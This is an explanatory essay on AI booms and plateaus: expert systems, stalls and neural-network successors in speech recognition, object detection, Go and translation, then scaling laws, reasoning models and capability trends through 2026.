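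According to Haigh, people called almost any program that used rules to automate a complex process an "expert system" in the 1980s and "business logic" in the 1990s. Eve Phillips's 1999 thesis on Symbolics and other AI companies of the 1980s, *If It Works, It's Not AI*, takes its title from this habit of renaming whatever succeeds.

Senator's counts of conference papers suggest that users gave up the name "expert system" more slowly than researchers did. In 1989 the AI association AAAI started a separate conference for AI systems already in use. The word "expert" appeared in six of its 30 titles that year, eight of 21 in 1991 and four of 18 in 1996. Over the same years, expert systems vanished from the titles at AAAI's main research conference. The numbers are small and vary widely (there was only one such title in 1992 and one in 1995), but they suggest that not everyone had stopped using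 expert systems.

The companies that sold general tools did badly. Their main product was the shell, an inference engine without rules, and customers soon learned that most of the cost lay in adding the rules. Senator cites estimates of about $1 billion for investment in 1985. Software Memories' *AI memories*, written by someone who worked with AI vendors at the time, describes a business that never grew very large and got more attention than it deserved. Relational databases also came out of research laboratories and reached the market through start-ups with university ties, but they became standard in nearly every large company. This was partly because companies fill their databases in the course of ordinary business, while the rules for an expert system had to be gathered by interviewing experts.

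### Is the LLM boom a repeat?

Senator wrote his history to draw lessons for the present boom. He counted papers at AAAI's main conference with "large language model" or "LLM" in the title and found one in 2022, two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. The first AAAI conference, in 1980, had eight papers with "expert" in the title. He did not adjust for the conference's growth, which accounts for some of the difference, but growth alone can't explain a rise from two to 264 in two years.

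He proposes three ways in which a boom can end:

- In disillusionment, expectations fail, money dries up and researchers avoid the name. Senator puts expert systems here.
- In realism, the boom deflates slowly while people learn what the technology is good for and use it as a component.
- In explosion, the technology meets or exceeds expectations and changes the world, as the internet did.

He thinks a slow deflation is far more likely for LLMs than AGI through further scaling or a disaster caused by careless deployment, the two extremes he considers. He admits that he also hopes for a slow deflation.

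The three endings are useful labels, but they overlap. By Senator's own account, expert systems ended in disillusionment for investors and in realism for the companies that kept their rules. The internet had both a crash and an explosion. An investor and an engineer can therefore describe the same boom as ending differently, and both be right.

The larger problem is that Senator sets aside the technical debate about LLMs, including whether they can reason and whether they will lead to AGI. That is a reasonable limit for a historical paper, but expert systems failed largely for technical reasons. Each new piece of knowledge took somebody time to add, and took longer as the systems grew. LLMs take their knowledge from text that already exists, as Senator points out, so that bottleneck can't stop them in the same way. Something else might, such as a shortage of good text, but the history of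 expert systems doesn't help us predict when.

LLMs resemble expert systems more closely in upkeep and brittleness. What an LLM learned in pretraining also goes out of date. An engineer who found a wrong answer from the expert system R1 could trace the rule that caused it, whereas an LLM's knowledge is spread over billions of connection strengths that people can't read. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a small test of brittleness by Haigh. He took a famous puzzle about a game show, in which the player does better by switching doors, and changed a word or two so that switching no longer helped. ChatGPT recommended switching in all six versions, even in one where the host had already revealed the car behind another door. It failed much as expert systems did on cases at the limits of their rules. But Haigh tested a chatbot from about 2024, and such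 results are weak evidence about reasoning models built since.

LLMs also have two advantages that expert systems lacked. The makers of Lisp machines were small companies selling mainly to research laboratories, while the chips for LLMs come from some of the richest companies in the world and no longer have to stay ahead of fast-improving general-purpose processors. And, as Haigh notes, the AI of the last century rarely left the laboratory, while large technology companies now use neural networks throughout their products. Customers are therefore less likely to discover all at once that the technology is no use to them, though investors may still have paid too much for it.

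Senator isn't the first to draw the parallel. *Learning from Artificial Intelligence's Previous Awakenings* (2018), an essay in *AI Magazine*, found that the expert-systems boom foreshadowed much of the excitement about machine learning. AI has grown enormously in the eight years since, so even if the resemblance to the 1980s is real, it may not help predict when a boom will end.

### What grew under other names

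The AI winter of the late 1980s and 1990s is much better documented than the supposed one of the 1970s. Haigh found that combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply from its peak in 1986, reached a low around 1999 and recovered fully only in the early 2010s. Grants became harder to get, which meant fewer places for graduate students. Senator ends this winter in the mid-1990s, while Haigh calls it a two-decade slump. They differ partly because Senator tracks research funding and new techniques, and Haigh tracks the name "artificial intelligence". The winter may have been largely American and British. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

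Technical work took a different course from funding. At IBM, Fred Jelinek's group had been working since the 1970s on speech recognition without any hand-written knowledge of language. Their program learned from a large body of text how likely each word is to follow another, and used this to guess which word a speaker had meant. Much of the text, about 100 million words, came from legal documents that IBM had typed into its computers while fighting an antitrust case. By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, though a mainframe took all night to process one sentence. By the end of the 1990s, cheaper computing, which had done little for expert systems, let an ordinary PC take dictation with the same basic approach.

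Probability also changed how AI programs reasoned. In the 1980s Judea Pearl, a computer scientist in Los Angeles, developed Bayesian networks, which connect beliefs to evidence and update them by the rules of probability. Suppose that 1% of disks are faulty, and that a warning light comes on for 90% of faulty disks and 5% of good ones. The chance that a disk is faulty ($F$) when its light is on ($L$) is

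$$P(F\mid L)=\frac{P(L\mid F)\,P(F)}{P(L\mid F)\,P(F)+P(L\mid \text{not }F)\,P(\text{not }F)}=\frac{0.9\times 0.01}{0.9\times 0.01+0.05\times 0.99}\approx 0.15$$

An expert system with the rule "if the light is on, the disk is faulty" would be wrong about 85% of the time. Suppose a second, independent test catches 80% of faulty disks and wrongly flags 2% of good ones. If the disk fails that test too, the probability that it is faulty rises from about 15% to about 88%. Some expert systems did attach a degree of confidence to their conclusions, but they calculated it from numbers that people had chosen more or less arbitrarily. Pearl published his main book on reasoning with probabilities in 1988, just as funding was declining, and by 1995 the leading AI textbook gave probability a central place.

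Much of this work went by other names, so anyone who judged the field by the phrase "artificial intelligence" would have missed the part that was growing. IBM didn't regard Jelinek's group as doing AI. Specialists in neural networks had their own conference from 1987, and by the 2010s it was much larger than AAAI's. In 2011 the chair of the main European AI conference invited machine-learning researchers onto its programme committee and found that few were interested.

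Many of the alternatives to expert systems achieved little. Case-based reasoning, which finds a similar past case and adapts its solution, dominated the 1990 AAAI conference as the likely successor to expert systems and then faded. Artificial life, which tried to simulate evolution and other biological processes in software, attracted much excitement in the early 1990s but did not last as a discipline. Statistical methods did much better, and they were already more than ten years old when expert systems failed. AI researchers asked in 1990 to name the next leading approach would probably have been wrong.

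The gap before a successor took over also varied widely by task. Companies that used rules to check orders could keep using them, so they faced hardly any gap. For the everyday knowledge that Cyc was meant to supply, nothing clearly better arrived until LLMs, nearly forty years after Lenat began. In parsing (working out the grammar of a sentence), statistical methods had displaced hand-written rules by about 1992, but attendance at AI conferences kept falling for another seven years.

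## What happened to speech, vision and game programs when their methods stopped improving?

Researchers in speech recognition, computer vision, translation and game playing kept regular scores, which expert systems lacked, so stalls are directly visible in the scores. Most of these fields stalled at some point, for one to about ten years. Nearly every stall ended when someone replaced part of the old program with a neural network.

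### Speech recognition after 2001

By the 1990s nearly all speech programs used hidden Markov models, which Fred Jelinek's group at IBM had helped to establish. The model treats speech as a chain of states, roughly fragments of sounds, that the program can't observe directly. Each state produces a short slice of audio and then gives way to another state with a certain probability. The program searches for the words $W$ that best explain the audio $A$:

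$$\hat{W} = \arg\max_W \; P(A \mid W)\,P(W)$$

The first factor measures how well the words fit the sound, and the second measures how common they are in ordinary language. *Rest in Peas* (2010), a blog essay by Robert Fortner, gives the example of "serve as the inspiration", which is ten times as likely as "serve as the installation". If the audio fits "installation" three times as well, the program still chooses "inspiration", because ten is greater than three. That choice is usually right, but when the speaker really said "installation", the program gets the most important word wrong.

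The approach improved greatly at first. In early experiments on Switchboard, a collection of phone conversations between people who had just met, programs got about half the words wrong, according to ISIP, a speech research institute. According to Fortner, accuracy on conversation reached 80% in 2001 and stayed there. More text and faster computers no longer helped, and researchers at Carnegie Mellon found no change when they checked in 2006. People get up to 98% of words right, so the programs made about ten times as many mistakes. The Pentagon's research agency moved its money elsewhere, and the US standards institute, NIST, stopped testing programs on conversations. Fortner concluded that the approach had "hit a dead end".

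Fortner understated the progress speech recognition was still making. IBM had reduced its error rate on a standard set of phone calls to about 15% by 2004, and NIST was still running tests on recorded meetings in 2009. An industry reply, Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet*, called his essay poorly informed and compared him to someone who declares aeronautical engineering dead because airliners can't take people to the moon. But Fortner had already granted that speech recognition was useful for narrow jobs such as taking down numbers. He was complaining about open conversation, where progress had become very slow.

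His timing was unlucky, because the successor was already working. In 2009 Geoffrey Hinton started a summer project at Microsoft to try neural networks on speech. Within months he and two graduate students had matched a system the company had been developing for more than a decade, as Communications of the ACM recounts. They kept most of the hidden Markov model but used a neural network with many layers to estimate which state each slice of audio came from. In 2011 Microsoft researchers reported that this change cut the error rate on phone conversations from 27.4% to 18.5% with the same training data. Another of Hinton's students took the method to Google, which soon put it on Android phones.

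The gain came from a better way of learning statistical patterns in sound, the kind of work Fortner thought had stopped producing improvements. Leading speech researchers had been looking elsewhere. In 2009 a group that included a co-founder of Dragon Systems, the best-known maker of dictation software, proposed to study how the brain processes language and imitate it. Fortner took this as an admission that computers would need real intelligence before they could transcribe a conversation.

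By 2016 Microsoft was claiming that its speech recognition program had matched human accuracy. *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* reported that professional transcribers got 5.9% of the words wrong on Switchboard and 11.3% on a set of calls between friends and relatives, and that the program did slightly better on both. A related paper, *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016), traced the commonly cited figure for human error, 4%, to an unsourced "personal communication". Another team then measured human error itself and found that people might do considerably better than Microsoft had reported, so the claim of parity was probably premature. Still, an error rate of about 6% is far below Fortner's 20%, even if the recordings weren't the same.

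### Object detection and the ImageNet contest

Computer vision had two well-known contests. The older one, PASCAL VOC, ran until 2012 and included a detection task. Programs had to find objects of 20 kinds, such as buses, cats and bottles, and draw a box around each. They were scored on average precision, which rises when a program finds more of the objects and falls when it draws wrong boxes. A perfect score is 100%.

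The usual method was the deformable part model. It counted how many edges ran in each direction in each patch of a picture, then compared these counts with a template for the whole object. Finer templates for parts of the object, such as the wheels of a bus, could shift a little to allow for different views. The program learned the templates from examples, but people designed the way it counted edges.

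From 2007 to 2012, the best scores in successive contests were about 17%, 23%, 28%, 37%, 41% and 41%. In *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) called this a plateau, writing that progress had been slow since 2010 and that entrants were making small gains by combining several systems. "Plateau" is a strong word for two slow years after a nine-point rise, and Girshick and colleagues were promoting a new method. *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, a retrospective by the contest's organisers, compared the entries from 2009 onwards on the same pictures. It found that the best score was still rising gradually for most kinds of object, but it also found buses, cats and television screens that none of the 57 entries had detected.

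The newer contest, ImageNet, was much larger. Its main task was to name the object in a picture, with 1,000 possible answers and 1.2 million labelled pictures to learn from. A program got five guesses per picture and made an error if all five were wrong. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account, gives the winner's error rate as 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 the best entry that used the older methods had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the 2011 winner's. AlexNet, a neural network from Hinton's group in Toronto, had an error rate of 16.4%.

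AlexNet was the only deep neural network entered in 2012, and none had been entered in 2010 or 2011, according to *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019). Without AlexNet, the 2012 results would have looked like the start of a plateau, but it ended the plateau before anyone had noticed it. Most entrants switched to neural networks within a year, and the winning error fell to 11.7% in 2013 and 6.7% in 2014. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives 3.57% for 2015 and 2.25% for 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained person. The organisers then retired the task.

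AlexNet used an existing design, the convolutional network, in which each unit of the early layers takes its input from a small patch of the picture and many units share the same connection strengths. This lets the network recognise a pattern anywhere in the picture after learning it in one place. Yann LeCun had built such networks at Bell Labs to read handwritten digits. Girshick and colleagues describe AlexNet as a large version of his design with "a few twists".

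One of these twists made it easier to train many layers. In the backpropagation formula of 1986, the error signal shrinks by a factor of $h(1-h)$ at each layer of hidden units, and this factor is never more than 0.25. After seven layers, it alone can leave at most

$$0.25^7 \approx 0.00006$$

of the signal, so the first layers hardly learn anything. AlexNet's hidden units output $\max(x, 0)$ instead. The slope of this function is 1 whenever the unit is active, which removes that cause of shrinkage. Another twist, dropout, switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step, so the network can't memorise the examples by relying on particular combinations of units.

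At the contest's 2012 workshop, researchers argued over whether this result would carry over to the harder task of detection. Girshick and colleagues answered the question in 2013 with a program called R-CNN. An existing program picks out about 2,000 regions of an image that might contain objects, and R-CNN stretches each one to the same size. A network like AlexNet then turns each region into 4,096 numbers, which a simple classifier for each kind of object uses to decide whether the region contains that object. R-CNN scored 53.7% on the 2010 VOC test, compared with 40.4% for the best older system.

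Part of this gain came from a final step that adjusts the boxes. Without it, R-CNN scored 50.2%. A system from Amsterdam that used the same proposed regions, but described them with hand-designed features, scored 35.1%. Replacing the designed features with learned ones therefore raised the score by about 15 points, several times what the field had gained in the previous two years. By 2016, the best average precision on ImageNet's own detection task had risen from 23% to 66%, according to slides from ImageNet (2017).

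### Why neural networks had to wait

Convolutional networks had worked since around 1990, but nobody entered one in the contest before 2012. LeCun, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for this work, have said that researchers in vision and machine learning had "largely forsaken" the networks.

Researchers neglected neural networks in this period mainly because of competition from support vector machines, which became popular in the 1990s. A support vector machine separates two groups of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest margin on either side. Training always finds the best such boundary, whereas backpropagation can settle on a poor solution, and a few thousand examples are enough for good results. A student choosing between the two methods in 2000 had good grounds for picking the support vector machine. Unlike in the years after *Perceptrons*, researchers now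 knew how to train hidden units, but neural networks weren't outperforming the alternative.

Neural networks weren't winning, partly because they lacked data. The VOC contest of 2012 supplied 11,540 labelled pictures for its main tasks, about a hundredth of what AlexNet learned from. Even in 2013 this was too little to train a large network from scratch, so Girshick and colleagues trained theirs on ImageNet first and then on VOC. Researchers had built ImageNet by paying many people online to label pictures, which would have been impractical in 1995.

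Computing power was also scarce. Nordhaus's rates imply that a calculation cost about 800 times as much in 1995 as in 2006. In 2012, AlexNet took five or six days to train, even on two graphics cards.

The ImageNet collection appeared in 2009, when suitable graphics cards were already on sale, and AlexNet won the ImageNet contest three years later. So if neural networks had been fashionable, image recognition might have improved two or three years sooner, but probably not fifteen. This may underestimate the delay caused by neglect, because fashion also affects what data people collect. Few sponsors would have paid to label a million pictures for methods that seemed to need only a few thousand.

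### Go had two plateaus

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 361 points and try to surround territory. A player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, compared with about 35 in chess. Looking four moves ahead means considering some 1.5 million sequences in chess and nearly four billion in Go. It is also much harder to tell who is winning in Go. A chess program can estimate this fairly well by counting pieces, but nobody found an equally simple rule for Go.

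Go programmers therefore wrote down what they knew about good shapes and standard sequences, much as the makers of expert systems did, but the programs played poorly. In Go, a weaker player gets a handicap by placing several stones before the game begins. In 1998 Martin Müller, a researcher and strong amateur, gave one of the best programs a handicap of 29 stones and still won.

The first successor was Monte Carlo tree search, which Rémi Coulom introduced in 2006. The program judges a move by playing many quick, partly random games from the resulting position and counting the wins. It then spends most of its time on the moves that look promising. A common version picks the move with the highest value of

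$$\frac{w}{n} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

where $w$ is the number of wins in $n$ trial games that began with this move, $N$ is the number of trial games for all moves, and $c$ sets how adventurous the search is. Say one move has won 60 of 100 trial games and another 5 of 10. With $c = 1$, the first scores about 0.82 and the second about 1.19. The program tries the second move next, even though it has won less often, because ten games are too few to judge it.

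Monte Carlo tree search needs hardly any knowledge of Go. By 2008 a program using it, running on a supercomputer, had beaten a professional who gave it a handicap of nine stones, and in 2012 another program won with four. Then progress slowed, and in 2014 the best programs still needed about four stones against strong professionals. Rémi Coulom, a Go programmer, guessed that year that a computer might need another ten years to beat a top player without a handicap.

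It took less than two years. DeepMind, a Google company, kept the tree search and added neural networks, one to suggest moves and one to estimate who was winning. It trained the first on about 30 million positions from human games. The resulting program, AlphaGo, won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. It beat the European champion in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016.

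As in speech recognition, the underlying ideas were much older than the successful programs. The physicist Bernd Brügmann wrote a Go program based on random games in 1993, thirteen years before Coulom's version made the idea work well.

### Translation between 2013 and 2016

By about 2003, the statistical translation that IBM began in the late 1980s had developed into phrase-based systems. These split a sentence into short runs of words, looked up how people had translated each run, and chose the combination that read most naturally. They had trouble when words that belong together were far apart, as in German, where part of the verb often comes at the end of the sentence.

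Researchers usually score translations with BLEU, which counts how many short sequences of words a translation shares with a human translation. The University of Edinburgh entered several kinds of system in the main annual translation contest. On one English-to-German test, its phrase-based system went from 20.3 points in 2013 to 21.5 in 2016, and a variant that also used grammar reached 22.1. Its first neural system scored 18.9 in 2015, the lowest of the three, but a year later the neural system scored 24.7.

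The neural system was improving by almost six points a year while the phrase-based system was gaining less than half a point, but anyone who compared only their 2015 results would have had little reason to choose the neural one. In late 2016, Google switched its translation service to neural networks for several major languages and said that human evaluators found about 60% fewer errors on average.

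The first neural translators, in 2014, had to compress a whole sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers before they wrote any of the translation, so they lost details of long sentences. Researchers addressed this with attention, which lets the network draw on the most relevant words of the original at each step. Three years later, attention became the basis of the transformer, so the design of LLMs comes partly from the effort to improve translation.

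### Chess never stalled

Chess players have ratings, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result. If one player is rated $d$ points above another, the expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A lead of 50 points gives 57%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

Richard Greenblatt's chess program of 1967 was rated about 1,500, typical of a club player. Belle, a machine from Bell Labs, reached about 2,250 in 1983, and Deep Thought, from Carnegie Mellon, reached about 2,550 in 1989. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, which puts it at roughly 2,800. The average gain was 47 points a year from 1967 to 1983, 50 from 1983 to 1989 and 31 from 1989 to 1997. The best programs are now rated around 3,600, although these ratings come from games between computers and aren't strictly comparable with human ratings.

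The methods behind chess programs changed several times. Greenblatt's program looked only at moves that its rules rated as plausible. Belle looked at every move, using special hardware that examined about 160,000 positions a second. After Deep Blue, programs on ordinary computers overtook machines with special hardware by getting better at skipping bad moves. In 2020 the leading program, Stockfish, added a small neural network to evaluate positions alongside its hand-written formula, and it later dropped the formula.

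Chess avoided a stall mainly because a program that searches more positions plays better. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, 1,250 times as many as Belle, and was rated about 550 points higher. That works out to roughly 50 points for each of a little over ten doublings in speed. Some of the gain came from better software, but faster hardware alone would have kept ratings rising for decades. New ideas also fitted into existing programs. Stockfish's developers could add a neural network without changing most of the search, so the new version didn't have to start at a beginner's level.

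Steady progress on one task may not help with any other. Communications of the ACM points out that the techniques used to master chess had little relevance elsewhere. The neural networks that ended the plateaus in speech and vision, however, proved useful almost everywhere.

### The plateaus compared

Each gap starts when progress with the old method stopped or slowed sharply. The starting years are approximate, especially for Go in the 1990s, when few programs had reliable ratings.

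| Task | Old method | Flat or slow years | Successor | Gap | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing conversation | hidden Markov models | 2001–2010 | neural networks within the old model | about 10 years | error from 27.4% to 18.5% |
| Detecting objects (VOC) | deformable part models | 2010–2012 | R-CNN, 2013 | 2–3 years | precision from 40.4% to 53.7% |
| Naming objects (ImageNet) | designed features with support vector machines | 2011–2012 | AlexNet, 2012 | 1 year | error from 26.2% to 16.4% |
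| Go, first plateau | hand-written knowledge | 1990s to 2006 | Monte Carlo tree search | perhaps 10 years | handicap from over 29 stones to 9 by 2008 |
| Go, second plateau | Monte Carlo tree search | 2012–2015 | AlphaGo, 2015 | about 3 years | handicap from 4 stones to none |
| English–German translation | phrase-based statistics | 2013–2016 | neural translation, 2016 | about 3 years | BLEU from 22.1 to 24.7 |
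| Chess | several kinds of search | none | – | none | – |

Four of the six gaps lasted three years or less, which seems encouraging, but neural networks ended five of the six plateaus, all between about 2010 and 2016. These five are closer to one precedent than to five, because the same graphics cards, large data collections and training tricks became available to everyone at about the same time. The gap was long in speech largely because the old method slowed down early, and short in image recognition because the old method slowed down just before the replacement was ready. If LLMs stop improving, the gap will also depend on how far along their successor already is. Benchmark scores may not reveal this, as the ImageNet results of 2010 and 2011 contained no sign of neural networks.

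The table also leaves out every task that still has no successor to its stalled method. In early 2009, that would have excluded transcribing conversation. Fortner's essay mentions two other stalled tasks, parsing the grammar of unrestricted text, which programs got only about 80% right, and learning what words mean from dictionaries and encyclopedias, which Microsoft's MindNet attempted until it was shelved in 2005. LLMs have since made great progress on both, so both could now have rows, with gaps of ten years or more. Other stalled tasks may never get a row, because sponsors rarely pay for yearly tests that keep giving the same result.

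## Did AI progress slow when larger training runs began to disappoint?

The main indexes of AI capability show no stall in the two years since larger training runs began to disappoint. In November 2024 several news outlets reported that the leading AI companies were getting less than they had hoped from these runs. Scaling had driven most of the improvement in LLMs until then, so a plateau like those in speech and vision seemed to be starting. Instead, the best models improved faster after 2024 than before, probably in large part because the companies had found something else to scale.

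### What the scaling laws predict

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI gave companies a reason to expect that bigger runs would pay in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They measured a model's loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the text that actually comes next. A loss of 2 means that it typically gives the right piece a probability of $e^{-2}$, or about 14%. When they increased compute $C$ and chose the best model size for it, the loss $L$ followed a power law:

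$$L(C) \propto C^{-0.05}$$

Since $10^{-0.05} \approx 0.89$, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%. A loss of 2 becomes 1.78, and the model now gives the right piece a probability of about 17%. Halving the loss takes $2^{20}$ times the compute, or about a million times as much. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) that this is a remarkably poor return, and that scaling looked successful because companies could raise compute so much.

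Later work revised the law. Kaplan's team had advised putting most of any extra compute into a larger model, so that a tenfold budget would buy a model 5.5 times as big and only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind found in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed one four times as large that had used the same compute on less text. They also fitted a formula with a floor:

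$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{411}{D^{0.28}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of pieces of text. The constant 1.69 represents the unpredictability of language, which no model can remove. For Chinchilla, the other two terms add up to about 0.25. Ten times the compute would cut that sum to about 0.17, reducing the removable part of the loss by 29% but the total loss by less than 4%. These percentages are rough, because researchers at Epoch AI later found faults in the fit and estimated the constant to be closer to 1.8.

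Neither version of the law predicts what a model will be able to do. A small drop in loss might come from slightly better punctuation or from learning to carry digits in long addition. A company can therefore train a model that reaches the predicted loss and still be disappointed with the product.

### Orion and GPT-4.5

The Information, relying on unnamed employees, wrote that an OpenAI model known internally as Orion improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that it wasn't reliably better at coding. Bloomberg soon reported similar trouble at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had been among the strongest believers in scaling, told Reuters that the gains from pretraining had plateaued. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that there was no wall. Both had a financial interest in the question, since Sutskever had just raised a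 billion dollars for a rival laboratory and Altman needed to raise money for OpenAI.

Sutskever explained his view in a talk that December, saying that compute keeps growing but there is only one internet. Epoch AI had estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), roughly 20 times what Meta used for its largest model of 2024. If training text should grow with the square root of compute, a run with 400 times the compute of Meta's would need all of it. With training compute doubling every five months, runs would reach that size in about three and a half years, by early 2028. The shortage Sutskever described is real, though companies can stretch the supply because repeating the same text a few times works almost as well as adding new text.

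OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, with scores that outsiders could compare with those of GPT-4o, its ordinary model at the time, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38% | 63% | 15% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 54% | 71% | 80% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9% | 37% | 87% |
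| Fixing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 31% | 38% | 61% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all four tests, and by a wide margin on facts, as one would expect from a bigger model trained on more text. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that pretraining had stopped working. But a much smaller reasoning model did better at science, mathematics and coding, and GPT-4.5 cost 30 times as much as GPT-4o for the same amount of input text. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its developer service that July. The larger run had produced a real improvement, but few customers wanted it at that price when they could get a better one for less.

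### How reasoning models learn to think longer

OpenAI had shown its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, two months before the reports about Orion. An ordinary LLM does about the same amount of calculation for each piece of text it writes, so it can think longer only by writing more. Users had known since 2022 that LLMs solve more problems if asked to work step by step. Reinforcement learning trains them to do this well.

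OpenAI kept its method secret, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published one in January 2025. Its model wrote 16 answers to the same mathematics problem, and a program checked which ones were right. Each answer then got a score that compared its reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Suppose four of the 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the steps in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. Over thousands of rounds, the model's score on the AIME competition rose from 16% to 71%. Its answers also grew much longer, without any instruction to write more.

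If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. Pretraining therefore has to produce a model that sometimes succeeds. The method also needs answers that a program can check. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a July 2026 article in the magazine Transformer, explains that this is why artificial training data works well in mathematics and coding. A model can produce many problems and solutions, and its makers keep only those that pass the check. Companies have built simulated workplaces and games for the same purpose, but it's harder to write a program to grade a legal strategy.

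### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and scored well above GPT-4.5, though Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had used less compute to train it. OpenAI has not published the training compute for either model, but Epoch's reasoning is convincing.

If a company has used 100 units of compute on pretraining and one on reinforcement learning, multiplying pretraining by ten would take another 900 units, while multiplying reinforcement learning by ten would take nine. DeepSeek reported a similar imbalance in its costs, with about $294,000 spent on reinforcement learning for its model R1, on top of about $5.6 million for the underlying model. As long as reinforcement learning was that cheap, it made sense to apply more of it to a model of moderate size. Doing the same with a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and money, because the model has to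 write out millions of long answers during training.

Epoch AI expected this to be temporary and predicted in its article's title that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. For about a year, it was cheaper to add compute outside pretraining, so GPT-5 doesn't show that scale had stopped mattering.

### The trend across the switch

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. No single benchmark would do, because most go from nearly impossible to nearly solved within a few years. The index gives each model $m$ an ability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$, and fits them so that the expected score is

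$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $a_b$ determines how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. This resembles the formula for chess ratings, with benchmarks as opponents. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models link their tests.

| Model | Released | Index | Points a year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | – |
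| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. A later estimate, with data to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. April 2024 is five months before the first reasoning model, so reasoning models can't fully explain the speed-up unless the estimated date is a little early. The earlier rate may also be misleadingly low, because GPT-4 was so far ahead when it appeared that the best score hardly rose for a year. Even allowing generously for that, the index shows nothing like the years when progress in speech recognition was flat.

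METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This 50% time horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). It had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but about every 89 days since 2024. Those rates amount to roughly fourfold and seventeenfold growth per year. METR has since corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, and other estimates now put the doubling time near four months.

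Small gains in reliability make a large difference on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes 12% of 20-step tasks without an error. At 99%, it finishes 82%. A reasoning model that detects its own mistakes can therefore have a much longer time horizon than its predecessor, even if it has little more knowledge.

METR has almost run out of tasks long enough to test the newest models. It estimated the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model it tested in March 2026, at 16 hours or more, and it considers anything above 16 hours unreliable. So we can't use time horizons to judge whether progress slowed in the second half of 2026. There is also reason to doubt that they describe ordinary work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, points out that a benchmark needs tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, which favours tidy problems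 over messy ones. Using OpenAI's data on its staff's work, he finds that the length of task OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implied.

Unlike benchmarks, this evidence comes from real work, so it should lower anyone's estimate of what a 16-hour horizon is worth. It is weaker evidence about the trend, because people give better models harder tasks, and a company's success rates can therefore stay level while its models improve. Four months is also a very short time to detect a change of pace.

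### What METR found inside Anthropic

The newest evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From August to late October, Anthropic let METR's researchers interview its staff and see unreleased models' scores and data on training and compute. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reported that Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on the company's own version of the Capabilities Index. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

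It attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives its estimate as about 80%, though this is very uncertain. If that's right, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before even without the extra help from AI. Staff members gave much higher estimates in informal polls, saying the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally faster.

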